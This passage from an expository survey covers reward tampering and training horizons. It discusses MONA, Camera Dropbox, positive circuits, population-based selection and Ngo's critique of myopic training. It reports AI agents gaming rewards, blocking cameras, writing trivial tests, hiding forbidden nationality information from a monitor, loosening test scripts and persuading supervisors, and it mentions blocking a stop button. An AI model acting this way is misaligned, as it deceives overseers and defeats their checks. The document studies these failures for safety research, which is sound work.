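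The agent therefore completes a 30-step seizure even though its horizon is only 20 steps. It would never have started if the whole gain had come at the end. If the episode were fixed at 20 steps and someone then repaired the channel, the agent would complete only the first part.

Holtman also considers a fixed stopping time, but uses it differently from BoMAI. A separate mechanism stops the agent after a set number of steps, while the agent plans as if the mechanism didn't exist. The agent then has no direct reason to disable the mechanism, and its plans include no final steps in which to hack. However, it still counts distant rewards when planning, so seizing the reward channel for a long time can remain attractive.

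The agent may also have indirect reasons to interfere with its safety mechanisms. In Holtman's example, an agent that wants paperclips plans to threaten people until they help make some. It expects the threats to work better if it first blocks access to its stop button.

### How later reward leaks into an episode

An episode boundary protects against long-term tampering only if reward received after the episode doesn't influence what the agent learns or plans within it. The training algorithm can reintroduce this influence.

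Many algorithms keep an estimate, v(s), of the agent's expected return from each state s. When the agent receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′, the algorithm adjusts v(s) towards r + γv(s′). This is called bootstrapping because it uses one estimate to improve another. If a time limit ends the episode at s′, the designer has to decide whether to keep the γv(s′) term. Dropping it gives no value to reward after the limit, while keeping it in effect treats the agent as carrying on.

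Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend dropping the term if the task really ends at the limit. But designers often use time limits only to give the agent more varied experience of a task that has no natural end. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the term and call leaving it out a common mistake. If the episode ends at step T, the value of a state at step t is then the expected value of

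(discounted reward up to step T) + γ^(T−t) × v(state at step T)

In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. In a gridworld with three-step episodes, the agent could earn 20 points at one goal or 50 at another, and lost 1 point per move. The agent trained with the extra term learned to head for the 50-point goal even from cells too far away to reach it within an episode.

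A designer who relies on the boundary for safety doesn't want this. Suppose the agent in the three-choice model has γ = 0.99 and 20-step episodes. A seizure takes 20 steps without reward, so it earns nothing before the limit. It succeeds half the time, and control is then worth 10 per step, for a discounted total of 1,000. The average value at the limit is therefore 500, compared with 100 for an agent that has worked honestly. To get the values at the start of the episode, multiply both figures by 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

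| | Reward within the episode | Estimated later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Seize control | 0 | 409 | 409 |

Without the estimate, working is worth 18 and seizing control is worth nothing. Adding the estimate makes seizing control worth four times as much as working, and both totals are then the same as for an agent with no time limit.

The algorithm could learn the value of control only if the agent sometimes experienced control. If someone restored the reward channel after every episode, the agent would never see what happens after a successful seizure. But if its control persisted, later episodes would begin with the agent in control and earning 10 per step. Suppose the estimated value of control starts at 0 and the algorithm updates it once per episode, using all 20 of that episode's rewards and its previous estimate. The estimate would rise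 to 182, then 331, and eventually 1,000. Once the estimate reached 331, a seizure would be worth 135, which is more than honest work is worth.

BoMAI has no reason to plan beyond its episode, even if its actions have lasting effects. The operator may return with different opinions because of what the agent said, but the agent gives no weight to reward in the next episode. Whether training that selects among agents over many episodes could still favour such influence is a separate question. BoMAI also evaluates complete plans for the episode, so it doesn't need an estimate of what comes after. But running it would take far too much computation, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. A practical version would probably need learned estimates, and its designers would have to set the value of an open door to 0.

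Reward from beyond the time limit can affect an agent's value estimates even if the designer drops the extra term at the limit. Pardo and colleagues show this for an agent that can't tell how much time is left. In the three-step gridworld, such an agent reaches the same cell sometimes with time left and sometimes at the limit, and the algorithm averages the two cases. Their formula gives a cell four moves from the 50-point goal a value of about 12, although the agent can't reach the goal from there before the episode ends. The agent heads for the goal anyway and loses a point per move, when it would do better to stay where it is.

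Telling the agent how much time is left prevents this but allows last-moment hacks. In another of their examples, the agent can stay put for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns 1 immediately and loses 1 at every later step. An agent that knows the time waits until the last step and then jumps, so the episode ends before it incurs any penalty. Similarly, when the hopping robot could see the time left in a 300-step episode, it threw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, although it would have fallen had the episode continued.

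Algorithms that learn from the complete rewards of each episode, without bootstrapping, avoid the leak even if the agent doesn't know the time. The designer could then hide the time from the agent, which would also make last-moment hacks harder to learn. But the agent may still work out the time from other clues, such as how far it has hopped.

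## What happens in experiments when the training horizon is lengthened?

In the three-choice model, an agent starts to seize its reward channel once its horizon is long enough to make this worthwhile. Testing whether trained agents behave this way requires changing the horizon while keeping the rest of the task the same. Researchers have done this by changing the discount factor, removing the end of the episode, or setting a hard limit on how many later rewards can influence an action.

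### Circling for praise

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) varied the discount factor of agents that learn from a person. The person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). The agent learns to predict these signals and uses its predictions as its reward function.

People tend to praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive reward than negative, including some whose agents played Tetris very badly. An agent with a high discount factor can exploit this by walking in circles, since reaching the goal would end the episode and the praise. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, repeating it forever is worth 0.5/(1−γ), or 50 at γ = 0.99. Two years earlier, Knox and Stone had described these loops, which they call positive circuits, in *Reinforcement Learning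 from Human Reward* and recommended low discount factors for tasks that end at a goal.

Their first test used mountain car, a standard task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. From recordings of 19 trainers, they built a model of what each trainer would reward, then trained new agents on each model with discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. With every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. However, the trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, and might have given praise differently if they had seen how an agent with a higher γ responded to it.

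In a second test, 42 people trained agents in real time in a maze of 30 cells, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success again fell as γ rose. The difference from γ = 0 was statistically significant at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.7, which is unsurprising with only seven to ten trainers per setting. Overall, 86.6% of trainers created at least one positive circuit. At high discount factors, the agents that did well had the trainers who punished the most.

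Knox and Stone then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start instead of ending the episode, and later reward continued to count. Performance was generally high for every γ below 1 and no longer depended on γ. The patient agents had avoided the goal because reaching it ended their praise, much as the boxed agent in Wei Dai's example gives bad medical advice to keep its operator in the room. An episode boundary limits what an agent can gain later, but it also gives the agent a reason to postpone the boundary if it can.

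These agents gamed their reward but did not tamper with it, since they left the trainer and the keys alone. Like a lasting seizure of the reward, circling keeps producing reward for as long as the agent continues.

### One step of optimisation and a forecast of the rest

An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to circle for later praise, but somebody has to direct its every step. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this the basis of a training method in *MONA*, whose title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward at that step plus all the discounted reward that follows. MONA adjusts it to increase only

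rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action in fact leads to. As with the approval training of Uesato and colleagues, a short-sighted agent can learn a long task this way, but only by steps that look useful to the overseer.

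The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired, high-return strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary but not sufficient. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to get a high reward. The number of steps a hack takes is separate from how long it produces reward, which is what distinguishes quick hacks from durable seizures. For example, the REWIRE action fixes every later reward in a single step, while blocking a camera may take a dozen steps and raise the score by only one point.

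The incentive theorem for MONA compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning at a single action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, it has one only on the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast. The proof applies the path criterion for causal influence diagrams, leaving later rewards out of MONA's objective. Because that objective includes the forecast, the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about how useful its present action is.

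One further theorem shows that MONA does at least as well as an expert from every state if the forecast equals the future reward the expert would collect after the action. Another shows that MONA finds a best possible policy if the forecast equals the future reward under such a policy. So if tampering earns the most reward and the forecast predicts that reward accurately, MONA will produce an agent that tampers. The method is safer only if the overseer forecasts something other than the reward a tampering agent would eventually receive.

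Varying the optimisation horizon, M, gives a range of training methods, from MONA at M = 1 to ordinary reinforcement learning when M equals the length of the episode. Each method maximises the discounted task reward over M steps plus one forecast at the end of them. Unlike a lower discount factor, this limit removes all task rewards beyond step M and leaves the weight of nearby rewards unchanged.

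Counting the forecast only once prevents positive circuits from returning. Suppose an agent is one move from its goal, the move earns 0.99, and waiting for a step loses 0.01. Moving now is worth 0.99. Waiting is worth −0.01 plus a forecast of 0.99, or 0.98, so the agent moves. If its horizon were two steps and the forecast counted at both, waiting and then moving would be worth 0.98 + 0.99 = 1.97. The agent would wait, and at the next step it would wait again for the same reason.

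### A camera that the agent can block

Camera Dropbox, the experiment that varies the horizon most directly, uses a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent can instead block the camera's view with a box, which keeps the episode going, and then push both boxes into the hole.

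The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and episodes last at most 50 steps. The designer's intended reward, which the agent never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. Tampering takes longer than honest work but earns an extra point. The additional steps would cancel that gain only if there were at least 100 of them, which is more than an episode allows.

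To illustrate how the horizon should matter, suppose the agent gets no forecasts and needs six steps to push in one box honestly, or 15 to block the camera and push in both. These timings are invented.

| Optimisation horizon | What the agent can see | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 steps | Only the loss of 0.01 per step | No reason to push a box in |
| 6 to 14 steps | One box, for a total of 0.94 | Push in one box |
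| 15 steps or more | Two boxes, for a total of 1.85 | Block the camera |

As in the three-choice model, the agent does its task only when its horizon is between two thresholds. A discount factor γ would produce a similar upper threshold. If the two boxes went in at steps 10 and 15, an agent with no other limit on its horizon would begin to tamper once γ reached about 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the best behaviour for horizons from 1 to 50 steps using value iteration, which calculates the value of every state by looking one step further ahead each round. They made forecasts from each state's value under the designer's intended reward, and added random noise to some forecasts to imitate a less reliable overseer. For each horizon, they recorded how often the agent pushed in no box, one box or two across different starting positions.

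| Overseer's forecast | Horizon of one step | As the horizon grows |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera more and more often |
| Noisy | Fails more often | Does the task without tampering at some horizons, then tampers |
| None | Fails | Does the task, then tampers |

Noise in the forecast does most damage at short horizons because a step towards the hole usually raises an accurate forecast by only 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest level tested, hides the difference between a good move and a bad one. An agent that looks far enough ahead to see a box go in can be guided by the reward of 1 for that. Even with considerable noise, some horizon gave good performance without any tampering. But a very noisy forecast was worse than none at preventing tampering, so a designer who has only a poor overseer may do better to leave the forecast out and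 lengthen the horizon a little.

The safe horizon also depends on how hard tampering is. In a modified version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it tampered. The number of boxes needed corresponds to the number of steps a seizure takes in the three-choice model. Enlarging the board to as much as seven by seven cells had less effect on the overall pattern, because it also lengthened the honest task. Designers of real systems will not know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative guess.

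Value iteration calculates the best plan, whereas most modern agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with such a network, training it ten times with each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released.

| Training | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box | Fails |
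|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with accurate forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

These figures confirm the original results but are not an independent replication, because Heath did not retrain the networks. They also compare only the shortest and longest horizons, one step and the whole episode.

MONA removed the incentive to tamper even for an agent that already knew how. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in case MONA had worked only because the agent never discovered how to tamper. They started with a network that tampered in every episode and trained it with MONA. It stopped tampering and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as a new network needed.

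Blocking the camera is tampering, but it does not give the agent lasting control of its reward. The agent gains one extra point, or a few in the version with four boxes, and the camera is clear again when the next episode starts. The experiments described here show that agents learn slower hacks when the horizon is longer. None of them measures tampering that gives lasting control, so they provide little evidence about how much more an agent would do to get it.

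### From one step to two in language models

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two tasks of two steps each. Ordinary training let the reward for the second step influence what the model learned to do in the first, while MONA did not. The feedback was otherwise identical, so this comparison isolates the effect of the horizon better than the REALab experiment, in which Uesato and colleagues changed both the horizon and the kind of feedback.

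In the first task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded according to the share of those tests the program passed. Another model had rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Because the tests were part of the reward channel, the first model could tamper with its reward by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

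With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training it switched to something even simpler, repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same constant. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on separate tests it had not written. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method.

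The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. They think the prompt affected what the model tried during training, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the horizon than about how often a model would write trivial tests under normal conditions.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then approved or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

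Models with ordinary training scored above this limit and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality indirectly in the summaries and to use it in the decisions. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, these models' decisions became much worse. The same change had no effect on models trained with MONA, which scored about 0.4. Each method had five training runs.

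Some of this hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the summaries were exploiting reactions the model had before training. Later the trained model did better because it had learned to read its own summaries better than the copy could. Both stages depended on letting the reward for the decision influence the summary.

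The monitor mattered less than the horizon. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

A third experiment found no effect of the horizon. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was sure to value the item more than the other did in half of them. Agents that optimised over the whole series could have taken turns winning at very low prices. They tried this and their rewards rose, but they then went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents also did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once. The result still shows that a longer horizon can make a strategy profitable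 without leading agents to settle on it.

### Forecasts that depend on results

An overseer who has to forecast the value of every action may be tempted to observe the action's outcome instead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the summary's approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The multi-step hack came back. The model wrote summaries that led the copy to take nationality into account, with no sign of it in the text.

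The model still optimised only one step at a time, but the approval for that step now included the result of the next one, so the later reward influenced the earlier action through the approval. The learned value estimates discussed by Pardo and colleagues can similarly let reward from after an episode ends influence actions within it.

Farquhar and colleagues order possible forecasts by how much they depend on results. At the safest end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task and approves actions that would help. This excludes any plan the overseer could not carry out. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful the action would be if the agent continued, which is roughly what the main experiments did. Further along, the overseer completes the task in a simulator after the agent's action, or lets the agent complete it there. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real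 outcome and computes approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Better forecasters are not necessarily safer. An overseer might set up a prediction market, in which people bet on how well each action will turn out. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly bet on a high score. They would have no reason to tell the overseer why the score would be high, so the overseer would unknowingly reward the hack.

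Heath replaced the accurate forecasts in Camera Dropbox with learned ones from two simple classifiers. One estimates the chance that the agent is on its way to doing the task as intended, and the other estimates the chance that it is on its way to tampering. Approval was the first estimate minus the second. No agent trained this way returned to frequent tampering. The best reported agent never tampered, but it did the task in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for accurate forecasts.

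This result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that cannot push one box into the hole cannot push in two. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most settings only once. The trials included horizons of one and four steps, too narrow a range to show where tampering would begin. Heath's formula also adds up approval over all steps within the horizon. With a four-step horizon, an agent might therefore gain by delaying the end of the task, as in the example of the agent that waits one move from its goal.

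### Hacks that a short horizon allows

MONA does not prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test in the programming task and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

In the three-choice model, a longer horizon could discourage these quick hacks if a monitor might catch the agent and take away its later reward. The experiments do not test this, because blocking the camera and writing trivial tests carry no risk of a later penalty, and the penalty in the loan task comes immediately. The results therefore support the model's prediction that longer horizons favour slower hacks, but leave open whether shorter horizons make quick ones more common.

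A short horizon can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues compare MONA with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game baffled experts, who understood only later how good it was. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In 2025 they therefore recommended that developers rely on monitoring for then-current systems and keep MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

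A longer horizon also does not always increase return. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example with two paths, in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The following rewards produce these totals.

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

Looking one step ahead, the agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path. Looking two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. Looking three steps ahead, it takes the upper path again. If the 100 came from tampering, the agents with one-step and three-step horizons would tamper, but the agent with a two-step horizon would not.

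The agent with the shortest horizon would get there by luck, because the first step happened to earn reward. A short-sighted agent can also complete a long hack if each stage earns reward, as in the three-part seizure. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks, because few long plans both look good and do harm unless they have been selected for it. They also note that their theorem is about what training rewards. A model may have picked up its own aims elsewhere, and those aims could extend beyond the training horizon.

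## Can training on immediate reward still produce long-term behaviour?

Designers set γ to 0 to stop an agent from giving up reward now for more reward later. But γ affects only the learning algorithm. Designers may also run many agents at once, copy the highest-scoring ones and discard the lowest-scoring. This selection can favour agents that give up reward now for more later, even while the learning algorithm discourages it.

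### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built simple tests of whether training on immediate reward can still produce long-term behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could learn to predict them better, or it could drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict. It has an incentive to drive users away whenever doing so would raise its score. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

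Their main test adapts the prisoner's dilemma. An agent plays each round against its own previous action, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2, whatever the agent did before, and raises the next reward by 1, so it is worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should defect every time, even though this earns −1/2 per round and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation counts as a failure in this test because the designer wanted an agent that ignores later reward.

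The agent can't see its previous action, and a single adjustable number sets its chance of defecting. The basic learning algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. When γ = 0, meaning that only immediate reward counts, agents trained this way almost always learned to defect.

A parallel test uses prediction instead of reward. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 at the next step. That guess adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. This resembles tampering, because the learner makes its test easier instead of getting better at it. Basic learners didn't do this either.

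### Copying the best performers

Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues added it to both tests and changed nothing else, keeping γ = 0. Learners in large populations then often sacrificed present performance for later performance. In the game, which the researchers ran with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, learners cooperated only when the population was large enough and the interval between rounds of copying was short enough.

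A short calculation shows why selection and learning pull in opposite directions. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability c at every step. Its average reward is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2

where c is the benefit from its previous action and c/2 is the cost of its present one. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Either would earn more at any given step by defecting, and REINFORCE pushes it that way. But population-based training compares whole agents, and the more cooperative ones score higher. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and frequent copying spreads it before REINFORCE can teach it to defect.

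Krueger and colleagues suspected two separate mechanisms and ran a control experiment for each. One was that selection depends on reward over a longer period than the learning algorithm does. To test this, they replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE algorithm, which adjusted the agent to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when T was greater than 1. Over T steps, constant cooperation gives up T/2 in reward and adds T − 1, for a net gain of T/2 − 1. This is a gain of 4 at T = 10 and a loss of 1/2 at T = 1.

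Population-based training produced cooperation even when it selected agents after every step, so a longer span between selections can't explain everything. The other mechanism is a correlation between an agent's present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to receive the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so training replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original has defected twice in a row and earns −1/2. If we follow the example one step further, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and training begins to replace defectors with copies of cooperators. Defecting raises an agent's score for only one step,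 so it cannot spread far.

The control experiment for correlation used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no selection among agents. This algorithm keeps a running average of the immediate reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. The agent alternates between runs of cooperation and runs of defection. While it mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 each, which raises the average for defecting until it exceeds the average for cooperating and the agent switches. The first defection in the new run earns 1/2, but later ones earn −1/2, so the average soon falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would have defected.

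In three of five runs, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. But in another set of 30 runs, only ten agents mostly cooperated, and these runs all began from a special starting point that included an invented memory of defecting and earning −1/2. Without it, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation could last for 50,000 steps. These results show that correlation alone can produce the behaviour, but not that it often does.

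### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping. Each learner normally stays in its own copy of the environment and collects the later benefits of what it does there. Context swapping instead rotates the learners through these environments, moving them after every step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the next learner in that environment gets the benefit of 1 and outscores it.

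This reduced sacrifices of present performance to nearly the basic learners' level in both tests, and no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time when it was used. It worked less well in the smallest populations with the most frequent copying, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and they became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict clicks, either with or without population-based training, which selected the most accurate networks every ten steps.

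Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and it sped up changes in the audience, which typically consisted of a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change once accuracy passed 60%, so greater accuracy alone doesn't explain the effect. Below 60%, they caused less change. Krueger and colleagues built these drifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify such effects but not how large they would be on a real news site.

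Adding context swapping to population-based training made no significant difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the simulated news service, because the audiences in different copies become different and a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly with the next. This problem didn't arise in the two simple tests, where a learner should do the same thing in every copy. A real service that changes its users is probably more like the simulated news service than the simple tests.

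Carroll and colleagues cite this work as an argument for keeping systems myopic, but it also shows that setting γ to 0 may not be enough to make them myopic.

### Tampering that an uncounted loop rewards

Suppose a coding agent works through a series of tasks, each a separate episode, and a test script scores its work. During any task, the agent can loosen the script that will score the next one. This takes time, which lowers its score on the current task by 1/2. The looser script raises its score on the next task by 1, and someone then restores the original script. Loosening the script has the same incentives as cooperating in the game.

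If a designer scores each task separately, the learning algorithm gives the agent no reason to loosen its script. But if the designer also runs 100 agents, each with its own script, and regularly copies the best scorers, agents that loosen their scripts will score higher and spread. This can happen without anyone intending or planning it. The agents in the game could not have planned anything, since each consisted of one number.

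Selection of this kind may favour durable seizures even more strongly, depending on when the designer measures performance. Krueger and colleagues selected agents by their reward at the last step before each round of copying. In the three-choice model, an agent that had seized control would earn 10 at step 25, and one that had worked honestly would earn 1. The 20 steps without reward, which discourage seizure when γ is low, would not count. Half the seizure attempts would fail and score 0, but the average would still be 5, more than honest work earns.

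Selection favours tampering whose benefit comes later only if the effect lasts until the designer compares the agents and helps the agent that caused it more than its rivals. If all 100 agents shared one script, loosening it would raise every agent's next score, but only the agent that loosened it would lose anything by doing so, so selection would work against that agent. Restoring the script before every task would remove the benefit.

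Selection is also limited to behaviour that some agent already shows. If each agent has a 1% chance of starting with a particular habit, a population of ten has about a 10% chance of including it, a population of 100 has about a 63% chance, and a population of 1,000 is almost certain to include it. Training a handful of versions of a large model and keeping the best therefore applies much weaker selection than population-based training. Picking one of 16 versions, for example, conveys no more information than four yes-or-no choices. It is not known whether selection this weak can produce long-term behaviour in practice.

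Recent work describes other loops that a designer might overlook. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that developers test a model before release, and retrain it or hold it back if they dislike the results. Whatever helps a model pass these checks gains influence, even if no reward depended on it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that hacking can arise without any change to a model's weights, through selection among its outputs or revisions to the instructions it reuses. In one production system, a revised prompt that copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations passing the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. Similarly, if an agent keeps notes between tasks, they could carry the benefits of tampering from one episode to the next.

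An outer loop can also reduce hacking. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another that did machine-learning research. The system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data hidden from the agent being rewritten. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the loop never selected for this directly. The rate on those tasks was 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

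The hidden data probably helped, since an agent would have gained nothing in the comparison by exploiting its visible score. Each candidate also started every task from the original code, so its changes to that code could not help it on a later task. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about delayed tampering like that in the coding example, where an agent alters the conditions of its own next test.

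### Is immediate approval safer than long-run reward?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues that myopic training would do little to improve safety even if designers could avoid these loops. His argument is about approval training, which MONA later used.

One objection to immediate approval is that it asks too much of the supervisor. When an agent sends an email, a supervisor who rewards results can wait for the reply, while one who gives immediate approval must predict it. In the coding example, suppose the agent deletes a test from the script. This repairs the script if the test was faulty, but inflates the next score if the test was sound. Under long-run training, the designer could reward the agent later according to whether its program worked in use, but a supervisor giving immediate approval has to judge the deletion straight away.

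Defenders of myopic training reply that somebody has to make such predictions anyway, because nobody can wait decades to see how an action turned out. They would rather leave the predictions to people, with help from AI, than to an agent whose idea of a good outcome they don't yet trust. They also hope to make the supervisor more capable than the agent, for example by having AI systems debate each proposed action in front of a human judge. Heath's imperfect overseers in the camera experiment prevented tampering, but they also prevented most of the intended work. Heath sees the main challenge as building overseers that have enough foresight without bringing the hacking back.

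Ngo also argues that approval has no special status, because for any approval function M(s, a) there is a long-run reward that leads to the same best behaviour:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

Suppose the supervisor gives honest work an approval of 1 and loosening the script an approval of 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the equivalent rewards are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for honest work and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for loosening. Working honestly forever then has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, while loosening the script once and working honestly afterwards has a return of −0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5. The long-run agent therefore compares the same two numbers, 1 and 0.5, as the myopic agent.

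Ngo accepts that this equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its training signal. If loosening the script adds 1 to the next recorded reward, the long-run agent's return from doing so rises to −0.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.4, and it does better by tampering. The myopic agent still compares 1 with 0.5 and works honestly, so myopic training does help in this example.

Ngo doubts that this matters much in practice. With even basic precautions, an agent exploring at random is very unlikely to work out how to alter the code that trains it. An agent that does alter the code probably already intended to, so the task is to prevent that intention from forming. This argument is plausible for an agent that would have to break into the computer running its training, but less convincing for the coding agent, which edits tests as part of its ordinary work. The coding agent could loosen a test script by accident,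 get a higher score, and learn to do it again.

### How mistakes add up

The main reply to Ngo is that a small error in approval usually affects only the action the supervisor misjudged, while a small error in a long-run reward can make a disastrous plan the best one available. An agent trained on long-run reward will look for any route to the state with the mistaken reward.

In the coding example, suppose that loosening the script takes three steps: getting permission to edit it, changing it and hiding the change. With long-run reward, a single error, the loosened script's inflated score, is enough for training to reinforce all three steps. With approval, the supervisor must misjudge every step. If they have a 10% chance of wrongly approving each one, and the errors are independent, they will approve all three in only one of every 1,000 attempts on average.

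Knox and Stone's experiments, in which patient agents circled for praise instead of finishing their task, give this reply some support.

But a supervisor's errors may not be independent. If the agent convinces the supervisor that the script contains a faulty test, the supervisor may approve the request for permission, the change and even the cleanup afterwards. The chance of all three approvals is then back to about 10%, because they all depend on the same false belief. Much of the disagreement is about how independently the supervisor judges each step, since approval is safer only to that extent.

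Ngo thinks that a supervisor good enough to train a capable agent will often be vulnerable to such deception. In one example, which *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts, an agent is writing a novel that contains pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether an early paragraph will help the book succeed, the supervisor has to foresee what follows. If they foresee the propaganda in detail, it may persuade them, and they will approve the paragraph that leads to it. If they can't foresee that much, they can't judge the plan for the book either. The coding agent's supervisor has the same difficulty when the agent explains why a test is faulty. Reading the explanation exposes them to persuasion, but ignoring it and forbidding all changes to the script leaves faulty tests in place.

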